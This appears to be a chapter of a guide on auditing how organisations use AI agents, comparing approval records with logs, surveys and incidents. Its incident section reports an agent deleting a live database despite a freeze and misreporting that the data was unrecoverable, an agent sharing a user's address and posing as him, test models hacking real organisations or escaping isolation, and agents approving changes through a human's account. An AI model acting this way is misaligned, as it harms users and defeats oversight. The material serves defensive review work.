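Using the log to judge individuals would also make it unreliable. If team leaders praised people for spending at least ten seconds on each draft, staff would soon learn to wait ten seconds. Workshop participants raised this danger as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people are under pressure to meet it.

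### Thirty days in the invented company

The reviewer now has the following comparison for the 30 working days:

| Item in the record (invented) | Expected | Found | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Orders, deliveries and returns | 700 of 27,000 replies answered complaints | Stop the use until somebody has tested it on old complaints |
| Reading before sending | Every reply | 310 sent unread | Remove the assistant's sending tool |
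| Order lookups | No more than two per reply | Three or more for 1,080 replies, from customers with several orders | Change the record |
| Tools | 13 approved of 23 | 11 used; one unapproved tool switched on | Remove access to that tool |
| Amount | About 900 replies a day | 900 on average, 1,090 on the busiest day | None |

Because logs can't show whether somebody has read a draft, the reviewer counted a reply as unread if it went out without confirmation or if the employee confirmed it within three seconds of the draft appearing. The count of 310 is a minimum, since it leaves out replies that employees confirmed later without reading the draft.

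It amounts to 1.15% of the replies. The replay before launch put the ceiling at 0.15%, or about 40 of 27,000 replies, and chance can't explain a rate nearly eight times as high. The reviewer can conclude that the forecast no longer describes how the company uses the assistant, but not that the assistant has started to ignore its confirmation setting.

The field for how each call was allowed separates the assistant's behavior from that of staff. Of the 310 replies, 287 went out after an employee had pressed "do not ask again", and employees confirmed the other 23 too quickly to have read them. Confirmation was on for 26,713 replies, including those 23, and the assistant sent none of them before somebody had confirmed. By the rule of three, the rate at which it sends replies before confirmation is below 3/26,713, or about 0.011%. The replay was right about the assistant, but staff did not meet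 the condition placed on them.

The company-wide percentage also doesn't show that six employees account for all 287. Each had the permission switched on for about six working days, and everything they sent through the assistant in that time went out unread. Reminding all 120 employees to read their drafts would mostly reach people who already do. The reviewer should ask the six what happened before anyone decides that they were careless.

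None of the 310 replies contained another customer's data, but that doesn't justify letting the assistant send replies unread. The true rate could still be nearly 1%, and at the rate from the last replay, the company would expect only 0.16 bad drafts in 310.

The head of customer service can't remove the button, so she decides to switch off the sending tool. Staff will send the drafts from their own mail program, which takes about ten seconds longer per reply. That adds up to two and a half hours a day across the company, which is small compared with the 30 or so hours a day the assistant saves. Staff can still send drafts without reading them, but only one at a time.

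She is less pleased that the review came five weeks after the first employee pressed "do not ask again" on 18 January, because the record listed use of that button as one of the triggers for re-review. The administrator now sets up a same-day alert for any standing permission in the log.

Staff used 11 of the 23 tools, but this finding supports less than it seems to. Nine of the 12 unused tools are unapproved and switched off, as they should be. A tenth, "create forwarding rule", is also unapproved, but comparing today's tool list with October's shows that a connector update brought it back. The administrator removes it at once. The usage log did not show the change because nobody had used the tool.

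The other two unused tools are approved. "Look up contact" searches the company's address book. The administrator switches it off because staff confirm that the customer database gives them everything they need. "List folders" in the document drive also had no calls in 27,000 emails. The assistant therefore probably needs it less than once in 9,000 emails, but that could still be once every ten working days, so the reviewer also checks the logs from the first stage. On a day in November when the drive's search function failed, the assistant used "list folders" 14 times to find the standard letters. The tool stays on because it is useful when search fails and can only read the names of folders that hold nothing confidential.

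## Why approval records miss actual use

Only one of the differences the reviewer found in the invented company, the 310 unread replies, came from staff clearly ignoring a condition. Reminding staff of the rules would have done little about the others, such as the forwarding tool that an update restored. A reviewer has to find the cause of each difference before choosing a remedy.

### Approving a product instead of a use

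Most organisations already had a procedure for buying software when AI agents arrived. Someone checks the vendor's security, the contract and the price, then adds the product to a list. This works for a payroll program because it does the same job for every user. But what an agent with a mail connector does depends on what employees ask it to do, so the approval record contains almost no information about how it is used.

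Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers for Illumio, a security company. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, thinks this is because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. He says organisations therefore plan to add limits once they understand the agent better, but rarely reach that point.

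A reviewer can often spot this cause by checking whether the record includes a verb that describes the work. "Email assistant, approved" has none. Another sign is a second department relying on the first one's approval. In the invented company, the personnel department might ask to use the assistant to sort job applications, and the administrator might find it on the list of approved software and give them access. Nobody would have lied or knowingly broken a rule. If in doubt, the reviewer can ask two of the approvers separately to write down what they approved, and compare the answers.

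### Inherited rights, and reviews that confirm everything

An agent that acts under an employee's account also gets any rights the employee still has from earlier jobs. Delinea (2026), which sells access-control products, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations with at least 500 staff. Clubic's article on the results, *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?*, reports that in half of cases the company lets the agent act with the rights of whoever started it instead of giving it narrower rights of its own. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of the IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

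Organisations are supposed to remove old access rights through periodic reviews, also called recertification. A manager gets a list of who can access what and confirms or removes each entry. SC Media argues that these reviews fail for agents because managers have to certify permissions they didn't request and don't understand. The lists name technical accounts without explaining what work they support. Many procedures also remove access only when a person leaves, so an agent set up for a three-month data migration can keep its database access for years.

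That article contains no data, and good counts of how often managers confirm a whole list without reading it are hard to find. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people about access reviews for *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014) and identified difficulties including the size of the lists, their technical complexity and human error. The study predates AI agents, which make the lists longer.

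A second Delinea survey (2026), of 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the United States and Britain, provides some indirect evidence. Although 95% were confident that their access controls would withstand an external audit, 26% reported audit findings about access that had recurred in consecutive years, and 25% had findings that had stayed open for three years or more. Reviews that actually removed unneeded rights should have prevented at least some of these findings.

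The length of the list makes it likely that a manager will confirm everything at once. In the invented company, the head of customer service has 120 employees with 13 tools each, so her quarterly list would have 1,560 lines. At ten seconds a line, she would need more than four hours. If the system shows that she finished in six minutes and removed nothing, she can't have read it. A reviewer can test this more directly by adding a harmless but obviously wrong entry, such as a right for someone who left last year, and checking whether she removes it. Grouping the list would help her far more than a reminder, since all 120 employees have the same 13 tools and she only needs to look at the exceptions.

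### Products that change and tasks that grow

An accurate approval record can become wrong when a vendor changes a default setting. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, instead of the user confirming each action. In October, the company extended the default to most of its Claude apps on the same kinds of plan. Administrators of large customers were to get an email first, and anyone who had set a different default kept it.

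Suppose a company on one of the affected plans had written "the employee confirms each command" in its approval and had not locked the setting. After the change, its approval still described a safeguard that most new sessions no longer had. Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than confirmation by hand, and it may be right. But the company now has a different safeguard from the one it approved, and nobody there has assessed it.

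Changes like this usually appear in logs as a sudden shift. If the share of actions that people confirm is steady for months and then halves in a day, the reviewer should look for an update that week before asking staff what they did. A new tool that nobody has used yet, such as the forwarding rule, causes no such shift in the logs.

Tasks tend to change gradually. In the Illumio survey, 70% of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Some presumably decided this deliberately, but it can also happen in steps too small for anyone to see as a decision. In the invented company, a customer emails to ask where a parcel is, which the approval record covers. The customer then asks why it is late again, and in a third email demands compensation. The employee keeps using the assistant because it already has the conversation,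 and by the third email it is answering a complaint.

The reviewer can see this by splitting the 700 complaint replies by week:

| Week (invented) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies to complaints | 20 | 50 | 90 | 130 | 180 | 230 |
| Share of all replies | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 5.1% |

A steady rise suggests that staff find the assistant useful for complaints and will use it for more of them next month unless somebody tests this use or stops it. Complaints caused by a delivery strike would have peaked and then fallen.

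### Confirmation prompts that become habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. These figures don't prove that nobody reads the prompts, though people often cite them as proof. If fewer than 3% of commands are harmful, a user who carefully checks each one and rejects only the harmful ones would still approve more than 97%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans. However, people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

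A better test is to plant a request that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so 110 dangerous commands got past both.

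The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which a person who has answered yes to the same question dozens of times starts to do so automatically. Part of the drop could have another cause, because the post doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the later figure.

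The 13.6% may not hold in an office. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify changing the default. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and called replacing careful manual approval with auto mode "arguably a regression". The fall within a session probably applies more widely, because older research on browser warnings and security dialogues also found that repeated exposure reduced attention.

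Besides habit, another problem is that many prompts give users too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it analysed. In 80 of them, actions had gone through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully can't tell what the command will do.

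*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that people write in advance with confirmation of each action and with automated review. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and their own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running, so a rule that tells the agent to ask first helps only if the person refuses when they should.

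Standing permissions reduce the number of prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent may do without a check. By June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, and another 5% allowed any command outright. These users had only tried to stop the prompts, and few would have agreed to let the agent run any command if they had been asked on a form.

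A reviewer reading a log should look at how people's confirmations change over time, not only at the average. In the invented company's pilot, staff caught 70 of 100 planted drafts. If the reviewer repeats the test in the sixth month and staff catch only 40, twice as many bad drafts will get through, and the forecast of misdirected replies will rise from 0.14 to 0.27 a day. The confirmation log could look the same in both months, with a click for every reply.

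### Connections staff make without asking

An employee with a deadline is likely to use a tool that already works rather than wait three weeks for approval. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees said they had bypassed the required approval process for using AI at some point. That includes both someone who pasted a paragraph into a chatbot once in 2024 and someone who does it every morning. A more useful figure for reviewers from the same survey, reported by Clubic, is the 48% of employees who said they always or regularly access company data through AI without formal approval.

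Similarly, 34% of IT leaders said that the most recent access given to an AI tool had come through a business team without oversight or an employee without formal approval. This question is better than most in these surveys because it is about a particular event.

Delinea's headline is that 87% of organisations saw an AI tool go beyond its intended scope in the past year, but Help Net Security explains that respondents had "reported or suspected" this. According to Clubic, about three quarters of them had confirmed it, or roughly 65% of all respondents.

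Other surveys compare leaders' beliefs with something narrower. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) covered 292 executives as well as knowledge workers. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence.

| Survey for | Broad claim | Narrower finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
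| Delinea | 99.7% have a formal policy on what data AI may access | About 51% check access against it in real time |
| Illumio | 84% have visibility into how AI reaches data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Okta | 90% of executives are confident of their visibility into AI tools | 52% of employees admit to using AI tools without approval |
| Cequence | 94% are confident their agents have no more access than they need | 33% "have actually done the work to make that true" |

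Delinea, Illumio, Okta and Cequence all sell security products, and each survey found a gap that its sponsor offers to close. The questions also make the gaps look wide. In the Illumio survey, at least 35% of respondents claimed visibility but could not audit every action. Both answers can be honest, because auditing every action is a very high standard. A company that checks access weekly rather than in real time counts toward the gap in the Delinea figure. Some questions barely distinguish between respondents. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, but few managers are likely to claim that their controls need no improvement.

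Still, around half or more of the employees in each of two surveys admitted to unapproved use, and people have little reason to admit to this falsely. It would be unwise to plan as if one's own staff were different.

The company's logs won't show a tool that runs on an employee's private account, but the tool's results may appear in the employee's work. In the invented company, the reviewer notices replies that include the depot a parcel has reached. Neither the customer database nor the standard letters contain this information, so it must have come from somewhere else. The source could be the delivery firm's website, which staff have always used, or an AI tool they have connected themselves, so the reviewer has to ask them.

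### Records written to satisfy an audit

Some records have every field filled in but still don't show what they were meant to show. *Who Approved This?* (2026) is a financial technology start-up's study of its own coding agents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a service company's controls. Its rules required an approval and a set of checks before anyone could merge a change into the main version of its software.

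While the company enforced the rules, every merge into the main version had both, but for 71 of them, an agent had submitted the approval through a human's account. The account records showed which account had approved which version, and transcripts of the agents' sessions showed which of those approvals an agent had issued, but neither showed who had made the decision. The records also gave only weak evidence of how thorough a review had been. Two engineers described careful reviewing that none of the recorded fields captured.

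Merges without the evidence occurred when somebody had switched enforcement off, a script misread the evidence or the destination had no protection. Three days after the study's cutoff, the agents were still using the same human account, although the team planned to give them their own identity and to describe to the auditor the approvals the agents had submitted.

This example comes from one small, candid company. An auditor who had checked only whether each merge had an approval would have found nothing wrong in the period when approvals were enforced. A busy team will make sure those approvals exist if that is what the auditor is going to check.

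Governments have had trouble keeping even a simple list of the AI systems they use. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office reported that 20 of 23 federal agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that 15 of the 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Two months later, it found that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but one was not AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations in 2024, but only about 5% of them were in the public algorithm register.

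The American audits mostly found faulty entries, and the Dutch audit found systems missing from the register, though many of those organisations weren't yet obliged to register them. The audits covered inventories of systems rather than approvals of agents, but they show that a published list can be inaccurate or incomplete.

A reviewer who suspects that approvals were recorded without a real decision can pick five and ask the people named in them what they considered and what would have made them refuse. Approvers who did make a decision can usually remember a doubt they had. Identical wording across many records and a burst of approvals in the week before an audit are also warning signs.

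### Asking staff so that they answer truthfully

Logs don't show why people do something, and they miss private tools, so the reviewer has to ask staff, who have reasons to be careful with their answers. Help Net Security notes that some employees in the Delinea survey had seen an AI tool reach more information than they expected and never reported it.

The wording of a question can make it easier to answer honestly. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission prompts with 16 participants, asked people how they typically handle the prompts. The choices included reading carefully each time, usually clicking "Allow" quickly, and often using "Always Allow" to avoid interruptions. It also asked how often they choose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompt. Both questions present the embarrassing answer as ordinary behaviour with an ordinary reason. It would be better to leave out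 the study's "It depends on the situation" option, because a cautious employee will pick it. The questionnaire was used to screen participants, and nobody tested whether the answers were true.

People's accounts of how they review work may be untrue even when they mean well. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites eye-tracking research in which developers' stated intentions for reviewing AI-written code didn't match how they actually reviewed it. Answers to "Do you read the drafts?" therefore mostly reflect what people think they ought to do. A question about a specific case, such as "What did you check in the last reply you sent yesterday?", is harder to answer that way.

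For the most sensitive questions, the reviewer can use randomised response, an idea the statistician Stanley Warner published in 1965. In one common version, each employee secretly rolls a die before answering yes or no. Anyone who rolls a one says yes, anyone who rolls a six says no, and the rest tell the truth. A yes then gives nobody away, because the die may have dictated it. If a share π of staff have done the thing in question, the expected share of yes answers is

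λ = 1/6 + (4/6) × π, which gives π = (λ − 1/6) / (4/6).

Suppose the invented company asks its 120 employees whether they have used an AI tool of their own for a customer's email in the past month, and 40 say yes. Then λ is one third and π is 25%, or 30 people. The die adds noise, so the true number could be from about 15 to 45. That range is too wide to follow a trend, but it shows that more than one or two people are doing this.

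An ordinary anonymous survey is more precise if staff trust it. The reviewer can check whether they do by including a question whose answer is already in the logs. If the logs show that 40 employees have used the assistant for complaints but only 25 report it, the survey's other counts are probably too low as well.

How the company responds to the first honest answer matters more than how it asks. If the first employee to mention a parcel tool loses access to it and gets a warning, the reviewer won't hear about any others. The company could instead give staff two weeks to declare their tools without penalty, and promise a decision on each tool by a fixed date. The protection from penalties shouldn't cover deliberate data theft, and the company should say so beforehand.

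### Three explanations from organisational research

Organisations had gaps between rules and practice long before AI. Three well-known explanations lead a reviewer to expect different things.

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, distinguishes work as imagined from work as done. People who write a procedure imagine steady conditions and enough time, but those who follow it adjust to missing information, broken equipment and queues, and the work usually succeeds because of these adjustments. On this view, departures from the approval record should cluster where it leaves out something the task needs, and competent people should be making them. That fits the order lookups and the parcel tools in the invented company very well. It explains the "do not ask again" button less well, because six employees pressed it and 114 with the same job didn't. The explanation would be stronger if the reviewer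 could show that the six had longer queues.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, and they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. They came to expect damage that they had once treated as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the engineers had largely followed the procedures, even as their standard for acceptable damage shifted.

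Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" describes something that a group does over time, though many people use it for any bad habit. The testers who stopped noticing dangerous commands after 50 prompts were alone in a single session, so tiredness and repetition explain their behaviour better. In the invented company, the dates can help show which explanation fits. Vaughan's fits if the six employees sit near each other, pressed the button one after another and say that nothing had gone wrong for the first. None of their unread replies contained another customer's data, and that kind of reassurance leads a group to relax its standards.

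Her account is also a warning to the reviewer. The company raised the limit on order lookups because staff had a good reason to exceed it. But if it amends the record every time staff depart from it, the record will always match actual use and no longer limit anything. The reviewer can guard against this by writing down, before looking at the numbers, what result would count against the change.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a more cynical explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt rules and offices partly because regulators, customers and the public expect them. When those rules get in the way of the work, organisations decouple the two. They keep the formal structure in place for outsiders, while people get on with the job and everyone avoids looking too closely. This theory predicts the pattern in the Delinea survey, where policies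 were nearly universal but checking was much less common.

We would also see them if companies took their policies seriously but their software couldn't yet enforce them. A reviewer can distinguish the two explanations by checking what happens after somebody reports a gap. A company with a technical problem will fix it or at least budget for it, but if the policy is mainly for show, the same finding will come back next year, as it did for 26% of the finance leaders. The start-up in *Who Approved This?* doesn't fit the cynical account well, because it examined the weakness itself and planned to tell its auditor.

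All three explanations can apply in the same organisation. Hollnagel's explains the most in the invented company, because so much of the unapproved use served a real need. Reviewers who start from the other two may look for someone to blame and overlook that a needed tool is missing.

### What the record is still good for

Approval records are still useful for reviewing actual use. The record required somebody to read each reply. Without that requirement, the reviewer would have had no way of knowing whether the 310 unread replies were a problem.

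A record also establishes who is responsible. Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved the use should be responsible for the outcome, and that security staff become responsible by default when nobody else is named. In Delinea's survey, only 36% of IT leaders could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. After a leak, the others may have to rely on the memories of the people involved, who all have reasons to remember the decision differently.

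Clear limits in an approval record also protect staff. Sixty per cent of the employees in that survey had felt pressure to use AI on sensitive or confidential data without being sure that it was allowed. An employee whose team leader wants the complaints cleared by five o'clock can point to a record that excludes complaints, but a record that only says "drafting replies" would not help.

But an organisation where everyone kept exactly to the record would work badly. Trade unions have long known that staff can put pressure on an employer by following every rule, a tactic called a work-to-rule. If the employees in the invented company had stopped at two order lookups, they would have complied fully but given wrong answers to customers with three orders.

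It helps to judge the need behind a departure separately from the means. The employees who connected their own parcel tools did need parcel data to answer customers' questions, but they were wrong to send customers' names and addresses to a vendor that nobody had checked. Banning the tools would stop that sharing but leave the need unmet, and staff would probably find another tool within a month. The head of customer service has the administrator connect the delivery firm's own tracking service, limited to looking up a parcel number, and adds it to the record once the reviewer has tested it. She asks staff to disconnect their own tools only on the day it starts working.

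## Testing the review methods against incidents

Real incidents are a harder test of the review methods than the invented company, whose problems suit the methods rather well. In five cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent did something nobody had meant to allow, and enough details are public to ask which review step could have revealed the problem beforehand.

### Limits that nobody had tested

Replit sells a tool that lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out on a project with a live database. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the database anyway. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of the account comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive,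 Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent's deletion of live data and called it unacceptable.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete data. A reviewer making an inventory would have found this when asking what each tool can change. Asking next whether anyone can undo the change would also have helped. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then recovered it himself. Tom's Hardware reports that Masad responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically. That is a much better safeguard than a more strongly worded instruction. The agent also said it had "panicked", but a model's later explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong.

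Meta's support assistant could send password reset links to people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts, and attackers used it to take accounts over. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, states that the tool "functioned as intended". A bug in separate code meant that the system didn't properly check whether the person asking owned the account. According to Gizmodo, Meta's filing in Maine gives 20,225 people affected and dates the breach from 17 April 2026 to its discovery on 31 May, 44 days later. SecurityWeek explains that the number of people affected may be smaller, because some of those who reset a password may have been the real owners.

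The sources differ on two points. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that people had been discussing the flaw on the messaging service Telegram since March. It also cites researchers who said that two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, didn't protect accounts. Meta's letter says attackers could log in only to accounts whose owners had not turned on two-factor authentication.

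Any threat model of an account-recovery tool should include a stranger posing as the owner, since spoofing is the first category in STRIDE. But Meta evidently meant to have a check against this, so a reviewer could have listed the threat and noted the check without testing it. The surest way to find the bug was to ask the assistant for access to somebody else's test account. A reviewer who examined only the assistant, and not the recovery system behind it, would have passed it for the same reason that Meta could say the assistant worked.

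Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, encountered a misleading permission when he let Muse, Meta's personal agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in late September 2026. *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes how Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Muse told him only afterwards.

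Robb learned that the cause was the "always allow" permission he had granted for his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports that Meta had said Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages. SiliconANGLE adds that Muse asks only if it finds no existing policy authorising the action. One "always allow" could therefore have stopped Muse from asking about any later action. Mint points out that Robb's screenshots don't prove this, and that a log or an explanation from Meta would be needed to establish why Muse released the address.

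A hands-on walkthrough would probably have exposed the problem within an hour. The tester would grant "always allow" in a test account, list a dummy item and have a colleague offer to collect it. Any buyer who collects an item has to know where to go, so the tester wouldn't need to imagine anything unusual.

Anthropic made the same kind of false assumption when testing how well its models could hack. It told them to break into fictional targets in what was meant to be a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left them with access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six runs. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

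Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, though the company had little to gain from publishing it. Anthropic names several checks that could have helped, including validating every path to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. The first is part of a good inventory, which tests what an agent can reach and records the results. Trying to open a public web page from the test machines would probably have revealed the mistake.

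Even an accurate inventory can't show what an agent will do with access that somebody gave it on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### A weakness nobody knew about

OpenAI also lost control of a test, but its environment really was isolated. On 21 July 2026, the company disclosed that several of its models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. They then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic summarises the case in its statement, and Chan (2026) mentions the disclosure in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

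None of the usual review methods would clearly have caught this. An inventory can't list a flaw that nobody has found, and a trial run in the same environment reveals it only if the agent happens to find it. Reviewers doing threat modelling could have asked what would happen if the isolation failed, and added an alarm or a second barrier. That would have been sensible, but it means preparing for unknown flaws, and a reviewer can't do that for every barrier in the system.

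The table rates the methods against the five incidents. "Clear" means the method's ordinary steps would probably have led a reviewer to the problem, even if the reviewer didn't know what was coming. "Hindsight" means the method could have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought of the right question. "Late" means the method could have shortened the harm but not prevented it.

| Incident | Inventory | Threat modelling | Hands-on walkthrough | Replay or pilot | Usage review |
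| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, deleted database | clear | hindsight | hindsight | hindsight | no |
| Instagram, account takeovers | hindsight | hindsight | clear | no | late |
| Muse, home address | hindsight | hindsight | clear | clear | no |
| Anthropic, open internet access | clear | hindsight | hindsight | no | late |
| OpenAI, unknown vulnerability | no | hindsight | no | no | late |

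A short test might not have shown that Replit's agent would ignore the freeze, since the agent could have obeyed it the first ten times. Meta would have learned nothing about attackers from replaying past support requests if the people who made them were honest. Threat modelling is rated "hindsight" in every row because it produces long lists, and each of these failures would have been one item among dozens. Even that rating is generous, since student teams using STRIDE missed about two thirds of the threats they should have found.

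Each "clear" comes from testing something or looking up what an account can do. People had relied on a freeze, an ownership check, a confirmation and a closed network, and a simple test would have shown that three of the four did not work as they believed. The freeze might have passed a test, but looking up the agent's rights would still have revealed the problem. These checks would be a good use of the invented company's last afternoon before launch.

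However, the table makes the methods look better than they are, because anyone who fills it in already knows what happened in each incident. "Try to recover somebody else's account" looks like an obvious test in June 2026, but the previous December it may have been number 70 on a list, behind tests that also looked obvious and found nothing.

### Which failures become public

The five incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Lemkin and Robb both had an audience and posted about what happened. Meta had to notify state authorities, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. An employee whose agent reads the wrong folder has no audience and may not know it happened, so incidents like that are less likely to be reported.

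Other cases become public through leaks. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions a press report that an agent inside Meta had exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised people. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta staff reported unwanted behaviour by Muse. One employee received two bank balances that weren't his. Another found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, which an inventory should list.

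Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that many apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, in which the model made up the details. That may be true, but the employee who received the balances could not tell whether they were invented or really belonged to a stranger. An organisation counting its own incidents will face the same difficulty, and should check where the data came from before deciding whether to count a leak.

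Public cases therefore over-represent famous companies and dramatic outcomes, and under-represent unnoticed harm. When Anthropic disclosed its incidents, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Incident records also leave out the faults that reviews caught, so nobody can calculate how well reviews work from incidents alone. Suppose 100 agents each have a dangerous fault, and reviews find 90 of the faults before launch. The other ten agents cause incidents. A journalist who investigates those ten will find that all of them had passed a review, and may conclude that reviews are useless.

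Dividing the number of incidents an investigation finds by the number of runs it reviewed does not give a meaningful failure rate. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, which would give a rate of about 0.002%. BTW Media objects that these runs differed in model, configuration and date, among other things, so the percentage does not describe any particular agent in any particular setting. The count was also incomplete. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic later found another case, from January 2026.

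Summaries of incidents can also be wrong. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes an entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), that refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. The site labels the text as AI-generated. A reviewer who relied on it would draw the wrong lesson about backups.

### Scoring an organisation's own reviews

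An organisation knows much more about its own failures than an outsider does, so it can score its reviews better. Four measures are worth tracking.

**Incidents foreseen** is the share of later incidents that the review had described. Somebody who didn't take part in the review should decide what counts, because an entry as vague as "data may leak" could be matched to almost any incident. A fair rule is to count an entry only if it names the tool and the outcome, and is specific enough that a reader would have known what to change.

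In Anthropic's usage review, for example, the first search found three of the four cases now known, or 75%. The true share is lower if other cases remain undiscovered, which is always possible.

Reviewers could foresee every incident by warning about everything, so the organisation also needs to measure the share of warnings that were false. A warning is false if the problem didn't exist when the reviewer wrote it down, which an administrator can usually check with a test. The lack of an incident doesn't make a warning false, since somebody may have fixed the problem in time.

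Automatic searches can produce huge numbers of false alarms. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic extended its search to 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to read, and the second scan led back to the same four incidents. That is more than two million flagged transcripts per incident, which was acceptable because a model read them. A person spending a minute on each would need about 150,000 hours.

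**Forecasts against observed rates.** The organisation compares each forecast rate with the logs, and also with the previous rate, which OpenAI's Deployment Simulation didn't clearly beat. For yes-or-no forecasts, reviewers can use the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

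Two reviewers assess the same deployment without talking to each other. The organisation then calculates their agreement in the same way as the usability studies.

Reviewers can also read the same material and disagree about what conclusions it supports. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The subject is far from connected tools, but it is a useful example of a disagreement that comparing two lists of problems would not reveal. Each reviewer should therefore also record a verdict, such as whether to approve the agent, before seeing the other's.

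### A worked example

Suppose the invented company tries this with its next assistant. Two reviewers write 28 different warnings between them. The administrator tests them all and finds that 21 describe real problems. The first reviewer found 15 of these and the second found 12, counting six that both found. The company has eight incidents in the following year, five of which the reviewers had described.

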